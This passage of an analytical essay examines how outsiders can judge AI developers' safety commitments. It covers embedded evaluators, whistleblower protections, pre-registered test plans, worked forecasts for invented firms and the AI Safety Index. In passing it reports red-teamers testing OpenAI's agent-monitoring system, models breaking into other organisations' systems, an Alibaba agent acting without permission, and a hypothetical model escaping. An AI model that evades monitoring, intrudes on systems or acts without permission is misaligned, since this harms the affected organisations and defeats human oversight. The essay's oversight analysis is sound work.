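Anthropic has delivered the most that outsiders can see. On 15 October it announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

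| Tier | What evaluators see | What they may publish | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Evidence for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, which studies biological risks |
| Second | More internal information | Their findings, without approval but with redactions they can publicly challenge | None |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Similar to the second tier | METR |

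Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, and it can redact only narrow categories of information. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, but that Anthropic became more open during the talks.

McCandlish said that METR's November reports came from a separate research project that began well before this arrangement. It is too early to know whether the embedded team will publish something that Anthropic would have preferred to keep quiet.

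UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників* notes that OpenAI promised a similar approach, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published comparable terms. One METR employee and one from the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and METR reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses. The work was useful, but it probably wasn't done to fulfil OpenAI's pledge, since METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, before either company had made a pledge.

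An embedded evaluator could see things that visitors miss, such as a launch date moving after a bad result or a team quietly repeating a test. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on risk, and compares the arrangement with the inspectors that regulators place in large banks. But unlike bank inspectors, who have legal authority, METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic chose METR for the role.

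METR also can't see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. Companies have good reasons to keep all three private, but the lack of access to privileged information could matter a great deal because executives often ask lawyers for advice before a risky launch. If the frankest discussion of a failed test is in a privileged memo, an evaluator might see the score and the launch but not why the company went ahead.

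People who share an office also tend to grow sympathetic to each other. Rotating the evaluators would reduce this, though each new team would need weeks to learn how the company works. A better safeguard might be to have two organisations work inside each developer and publish separately, so that each could notice what the other left out.

### What staff can reveal

Employees can explain why a company made a decision, which is usually the hardest thing for an evaluator to find out. Much of the evidence about GPT-4o's rushed tests and the Bing trial in India came from current or former staff. But only a few people may know about a particular result, and the company can often work out who talked.

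California's SB 53 protects some employees who report concerns. A developer can't punish staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the company has broken the law. Since the law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, a report that a developer ignored a failed threshold in its framework could qualify for protection. Large developers must also let these staff report concerns anonymously within the company.

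The law doesn't cover everyone who might know about a bad result. It may not cover a product engineer who saw the test results but isn't responsible for safety incidents, or a safety researcher who talks to a reporter. A warning to the attorney general can also stay confidential, so it might stop a bad launch without adding to the public record.

Employees' shares give them another reason to keep quiet. Suppose an engineer holds $5 million of her employer's shares, half of them unvested, meaning she would lose them if she left now. If she reveals a failed test and the share price falls by 2%, she loses $100,000. If the company dismisses her, she loses $2.5 million, so she has a strong reason to say nothing even if she doesn't care about the share price. Companies could remove much of this pressure by letting staff who make a protected disclosure keep their unvested shares.

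NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares had vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone. Someone who gives up a large sum to speak is more credible than someone who stands to gain from praising his employer. But Coxon warned about the technology in general, so his warning is better evidence of what one insider feared than of how Anthropic had treated a failed test. Silence from the staff who stayed is weak evidence that nothing was wrong, because most of them would lose by speaking.

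### Plans lodged before the result

An outsider can verify a delay much more easily if the company recorded its plans before it knew the result. In January, Lark, the invented company, could give a registrar a sealed file listing its tests, the number of attempts allowed, the pass mark, the launch date and expected weekly sales. To change the file, Lark would have to add a dated entry with a reason and leave the earlier version in place.

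The registrar could then tell apart the two delays that looked identical from outside. If Lark failed its test in June and moved the launch by six weeks the next day, the file would support its account. If a fire at a data centre had already delayed the launch by five weeks, an earlier entry would show that. The expected sales would also help an outsider estimate what the delay cost without relying on a figure the company produced afterwards.

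Lark could keep its plans from competitors at first by publishing only a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents. Anyone who later saw the file could recalculate the code, and if somebody had changed even one date, the codes would not match. But the fingerprint proves only that the file existed in that form. Lark could secretly prepare five files with different dates and reveal the most flattering one, so it needs a registrar who accepts only one plan for each model.

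The register should become public on a fixed date even if Lark never launches the model. Otherwise cancelled models would stay hidden, as many of the unsuccessful antidepressant trials did. Six months after the planned launch might be a reasonable compromise between public scrutiny and commercial secrecy.

A company could still cheat by running the tests informally in December and then writing a plan it already knew the model would pass. It could also lodge an unrealistically early launch date and later present an ordinary delay as a sacrifice for safety. The registrar could catch some of this by comparing the lodged date with the one in the company's board papers and customer contracts, and by checking the computing records for tests missing from the file.

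Random checks would help outsiders find results that a company left out. Suppose Lark ran 200 tests and left 10 out of its report. An evaluator who picks 20 tests at random from a complete list and compares them with the report has a 66% chance of finding at least one omission. With 40 tests, the chance is 90%. The complete list has to come from a source Lark can't easily edit, such as the records of the cloud company that supplied the computing.

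Anthropic and METR could start doing this without a new law, because METR already has staff at Anthropic. If Anthropic had recorded its original November date for pretraining with METR, critics would not have had to take the company's word that the date had moved.

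## How can a developer be judged before the next costly test?

Investors, regulators, employees and journalists often have to decide how far to trust a developer before its next bad result. They can make a rough forecast in six steps. The forecast will depend on guesses, but writing the guesses down lets others challenge them.

### Six steps

1. Write down the decision the company may face. Nobody can settle later whether a company "acted responsibly", so the question should name the test, the result and the action.
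2. Find the largest net cost the company has already borne for safety. If the company has never given up anything material, the answer is zero.
3. Estimate what the coming decision would cost, and compare the two figures. Include customers who might leave for a rival.
4. Check what binds the company and who would see a breach. Find out who can change the safety policy and how quickly, who receives the test results, and whether those people may speak publicly.
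5. List other explanations for the company's past good conduct. For example, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group, which might look like restraint. But Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the company reportedly did so at the US government's request.
6. State a probability, date it, and say what would change it.

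Different observers will find different steps easier. An employee may know the planned launch date, and a regulator can sometimes demand documents. An investor can estimate the cost of a delay. A journalist can put the same question to every developer and compare the answers.

### Heron's next model

Heron is an invented developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. Last spring its new model failed the hacking test in its published policy, and Heron held the model back for six weeks to improve the safeguards. The chief executive can revise that policy at any time. An outside evaluator works inside the company and sees almost everything the staff see, but her contract forbids her to publish.

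An investor wants to know what Heron will do with its next model, due in June. She writes down a question: if the model fails the 1 January version of the hacking test, will Heron keep it off sale until the safeguards pass?

Heron had expected last spring's model to raise revenue by 5%, so the six-week delay lost it about $115 million. Better safeguards saved $15 million in fraud, for a net cost of $100 million. This time the engineers think the safeguards would take four months. The new model should raise revenue by 10%, so the delay would lose about $670 million in sales, and the investor adds $330 million for customers who would go to a rival. Waiting would cost $1 billion in total, ten times as much as before.

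Little binds Heron to wait. The evaluator would see a breach and could warn the directors, but the public would learn of it only if she resigned or broke her contract. The delay in the spring may also have had another cause, since it came two weeks after a much-publicised break-in by another developer's model, when any company might have been cautious. The investor guesses that 80% of committed companies and 50% of opportunistic ones would have waited. By Bayes' rule, those guesses raise her probability that Heron is committed from 50% to 62%.

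She then guesses how many companies of each kind would wait at different costs.

| What waiting would cost Heron | Committed companies that would wait | Opportunistic companies that would wait | Probability that Heron waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of extra sales: $100 million | 80% | 40% | 65% |
| Four months of extra sales and some customers: $1 billion | 60% | 15% | 43% |
| Its lead over its rivals: $10 billion | 40% | 5% | 27% |
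| A halt with no end date: perhaps half the company's value | 15% | 1% | 10% |

Her estimate for June is 43%. It depends less on the initial probability that Heron was committed than on the cost. Starting from 30% would give 33%, and starting from 70% would give about 50%.

The table also shows that good character alone achieves little. Even if the investor learned for certain that Heron was committed, her estimate for the $10 billion decision would rise only from 27% to 40%.

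Changing the evaluator's contract might help more. If she could publish, perhaps 70% of committed companies and 35% of opportunistic ones would wait at a cost of $1 billion, and the estimated probability that Heron waits in June would rise from 43% to 57%. Loosening its policy in May would count against Heron. If 10% of committed companies and 40% of opportunistic ones would do that just before a launch, the probability that Heron is committed would drop to 29%, and the probability that it waits would drop from 43% to 28%.

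### From a small sacrifice to a very large one

The lower rows of the table are the least reliable, because no leading AI developer is known to have given up anything on that scale for safety. OpenAI's early history suggests that smaller cases can be a poor guide. In February 2019, it announced that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, and it released the model in stages over the rest of the year. OpenAI had no chatbot to sell at the time, so it gave up little money. Five years later, when it had customers and rivals, it squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a week.

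OpenAI's staff had changed as well as the stakes. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, another post on the Tech Trenches blog, reports that Dario Amodei led the team that built GPT-2 and that Jack Clark made the public case for withholding it. Both later helped found Anthropic. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of money from that of losing cautious staff. Either way, an observer who relied on OpenAI's conduct in 2019 would have been misled.

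A fictional news report posted on an internet forum around 1 April 2026 gives some idea of how large a sacrifice could become. In it, Anthropic stops training new models because its safety techniques no longer work well enough, but keeps selling its existing products. Its author guessed that Anthropic would lose 50% to 70% of its value, or $150 billion to $250 billion, and that other AI-related companies would lose more than $800 billion within two days. In the story, politicians who had dismissed warnings about AI start to listen because nobody would spend that much on a publicity stunt, and five governments promptly call for emergency talks.

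Several readers found this implausible. One objected that Anthropic would never halt over a vague statement about inadequate techniques, and that the world would want specific, frightening evidence. Another said he would have thought the company irrational. The author accepted that the halt needed a better explanation and that the governments had reacted too quickly, but still thought it wrong to assume that a halt by one company would achieve nothing.

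One reply sketched a more gradual version, in which Anthropic has a two-month lead when it finds that its best model is dangerous. The company tries the cheapest repairs first while its market value falls by perhaps $2 billion a day, the commenter guesses. After three weeks, 40% of the staff are working on the problem. With a month of the lead left, everybody is eager to release a version whose test results are inconclusive.

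During a very expensive hold, a company would probably decide every week whether to continue, as the total cost rose and its lead shrank. If it had a 90% chance of continuing each week, it would have only a 43% chance of lasting eight weeks. A forecast should therefore cover how long the company will hold out, as well as whether it will start.

Anthropic has grown much larger since the story appeared. In the weeks after its listing, the stock market valued it at $1.3 trillion to $2 trillion, so a fall of 50% to 70% would now erase $650 billion to $1.4 trillion. By the rough guess used earlier, Anthropic may have lost about $1.4 billion in sales by withholding Mythos, as well as part of its lead. The imagined halt could cost up to a thousand times as much, though lost market value is not the same as lost sales.

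Nobody knows how quickly a company's willingness to accept a cost falls over such a range. Suppose Anthropic would certainly repeat the Mythos decision at the same cost. If each tenfold rise in cost reduced the probability of acceptance by a quarter, Anthropic would have a 42% chance of accepting a cost a thousand times as high. If each tenfold rise halved the probability, the chance would be 13%. The Mythos decision fits both assumptions equally well.

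A more hopeful possibility is that a company would accept a bigger loss to prevent a bigger harm, since a halt would presumably follow a much more alarming test result than any so far. A director who would not give up $10 billion over a model's hacking skills might do so if a test indicated that the model was about to escape for good, and she believed the result.

### The AI Safety Index

Several organisations rate developers' safety practices, which could save an observer much of the work. The best known of these ratings is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its July edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas the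 experts knew about, with no fixed weights for the indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas.

| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
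| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", because a pledge that depends on competitors' conduct gives every company a reason to match the least careful one.

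The Future of Life Institute wants the Index to help people tell genuine safety measures from empty commitments. As well as documents, reviewers considered how models performed on safety benchmarks, how companies responded to serious incidents, and what had happened to whistleblowers. They also credited Anthropic with firm limits on domestic surveillance. Anthropic had given up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. That shows how the company acted when a decision cost it money, though the decision did not follow a safety test. The reviewers still criticised some of the company's military work.

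But none of the 37 indicators directly measures what a company gave up after a model failed a test. The institute also can't verify companies' statements and has to assume that their official reports are true. And it stopped collecting evidence before the July break-ins, the training pauses that followed, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Index therefore mostly measures policies, published practices and known harms. An observer can learn a lot from it about step four (what binds a company and who would see a breach), but very little about steps two and three.

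Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute that issues the grades has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safeguards. These points could explain why the grades are generally so low, but they don't cast doubt on the weakening of the pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts.

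### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (CSET, 2023) describes four ways governments and companies can make their intentions believable. Co-author Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for example by building expensive testing facilities.
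- Instalment costs continue into the future. A company that agrees to regular outside checks has to put up with each one.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the company can recover them later if it behaves in a certain way. Lark's $400 million deposit would be of this kind.

These are useful for comparing what developers offer. Heron's policy ties its hands only loosely, because the chief executive can release the company from it. A testing facility shows that a company was once willing to spend money on safety, but the money is gone whether or not the company launches a dangerous model, so it has little effect on that decision. Instalment costs are useful because people notice if the company stops paying, and this may happen months before a launch. A deposit is better still, because the company can lose it by breaking its word.

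CSET warns that signals can contradict each other and that audiences can misread them. Reviewers for the Index found such a contradiction at OpenAI, which had called for global institutions to slow AI down when necessary, yet opposed California's SB 53. An observer should count both the call and the opposition. CSET also notes that openness can conflict with privacy and security. A developer that refuses to publish how its model broke into a bank may be hiding a failure or keeping the method from criminals.

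### Which early signs are hardest to imitate

An observer who can't wait for a crisis should give most weight to the signs that an insincere company would find hardest to copy. The signs below are listed from hardest to easiest to copy, though the order is a judgement.

| Sign | How an insincere company could imitate it |
|---|---|
| Somebody outside the company can veto a launch | Choose a friendly outsider, or keep the power to replace them |
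| Outside evaluators can publish without permission | Keep the important documents and meetings out of their reach |
| The company publishes an embarrassing result that nobody was about to discover | Confess to something minor |
| Staff who object keep their jobs, their shares and their freedom to speak | Treat the famous ones well |
| Evaluators work inside the company but cannot publish | Host them and ignore them |
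| The company has a large safety team | Give the team work that also improves the product |
| The company has a detailed safety framework and a good rating | Hire people to write documents |

A real veto is hard to fake because the company loses control of the launch the first time someone uses it. Few developers come close to offering one. OpenAI's leaders can override even the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, and the reviewers wanted that power removed. The reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, could stop a launch.

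The terms of an evaluation arrangement matter as much as its label. By December 2026, OpenAI was allowing what the blogger Zvi, in *AI #197*, called "at least some form of embedded evaluators". That arrangement could belong in the second row or the fifth, depending on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

A result is embarrassing if a developer's rivals would want to repeat it and its own sales staff would not. *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos while withholding the model. That was unusually open, but Anthropic's sales staff could have quoted the card's main finding, which was about the model's hacking skills. Only a rival's sales staff would quote Anthropic's account of how its models had broken into other organisations. The newsletter The Signal called that account the most operationally specific document any frontier developer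 had published about its own incidents. The account is better evidence of good faith than the system card, though Anthropic wrote it after the break-ins were already public.

Outsiders find it harder to judge how companies treat dissenters, because companies settle many disputes privately. A written policy is weaker evidence than a company's record. The reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies. A job candidate could learn more by asking the company what happened to the last three people who argued against a launch, and then checking the answer with them.

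Treating dissenters well is stronger evidence of good faith than a big safety budget, because it takes years of tolerating criticism. But an opportunistic company may also tolerate criticism as long as it is harmless to the company, so this is weaker evidence than an unprompted confession.

### What happens when companies learn the checklist

Any list like this one loses some of its value once companies know people use it. The Index shows how easily this can happen. The Future of Life Institute publishes advice for each company on how to raise its score "with relatively modest effort", and one of the 37 indicators records whether a company completed the institute's own questionnaire. The overall score is an average, so a company could gain a third of a point without ever delaying a model, by raising its grade for information sharing from D to B. That gain is larger than the gap between OpenAI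 and Google DeepMind.

If Heron publishes a whistleblowing policy to get a better grade, its staff still gain a policy. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the questionnaire was already influencing discussions inside companies. But a rating can improve companies' conduct while becoming a worse predictor of it, so a rising score doesn't prove that a company would give up more for safety than before.

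Rosenstock distinguishes signals people design for a purpose from by-products of developing technology. By-products are harder to stage. An investor could count the days between the last safety test and the launch, see how often launch dates moved after a bad result, or check how long safety staff stayed. A company can manipulate these too, for example by paying unhappy staff to stay another year, but to do so it would have to change how it runs the business.

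Observers can also make their checks less predictable. A regulator might publish all its questions but choose at random which answers to verify, as tax inspectors do with returns. Keeping the questions secret would make cheating harder still, but honest companies would not know what to improve, and nobody could tell whether the regulator was treating all companies fairly.

Making every signal of good faith more expensive is also only a partial answer. Rosenstock warns that companies may not be able to send expensive signals and still compete successfully. If observers trusted only companies that gave up a tenth of their revenue, the most sincere ones might go bankrupt.

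### How to avoid punishing honesty

Observers looking for bad faith can also create it by punishing developers that disclose problems. Suppose a developer, Heron, discovers that one of its models broke into another company's systems, and thinks there is a 20% chance that outsiders will find out. Heron would lose $100 million in contracts if it announced the break-in and $300 million if it were caught hiding it. Hiding it therefore has an expected cost of $60 million, so Heron will keep quiet if it is opportunistic. If it is committed to safety, it will announce the break-in and lose $40 million more than it would expect to lose by hiding it.

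Honesty would become the cheaper choice if the chance of discovery rose above 33%, the loss from getting caught rose above $500 million, or the loss from owning up fell below $60 million. Outside evaluators can help raise the chance of discovery, and regulators can help raise the loss from getting caught. The loss from owning up depends on customers, investors and journalists.

Still, a confession should not excuse everything. If it did, Heron could be careless with other people's systems and apologise each time. It is better to judge the fault and the disclosure separately, and to punish concealment on top of the original harm. Reviewers for the Index did something similar with Alibaba, whose AI agent had acted without permission. They recorded the incident but also credited the company with having "properly addressed it".

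A journalist who reports Heron's confession can also ask every other developer whether it has searched its own records for similar break-ins, how many test runs it checked, and what it found.
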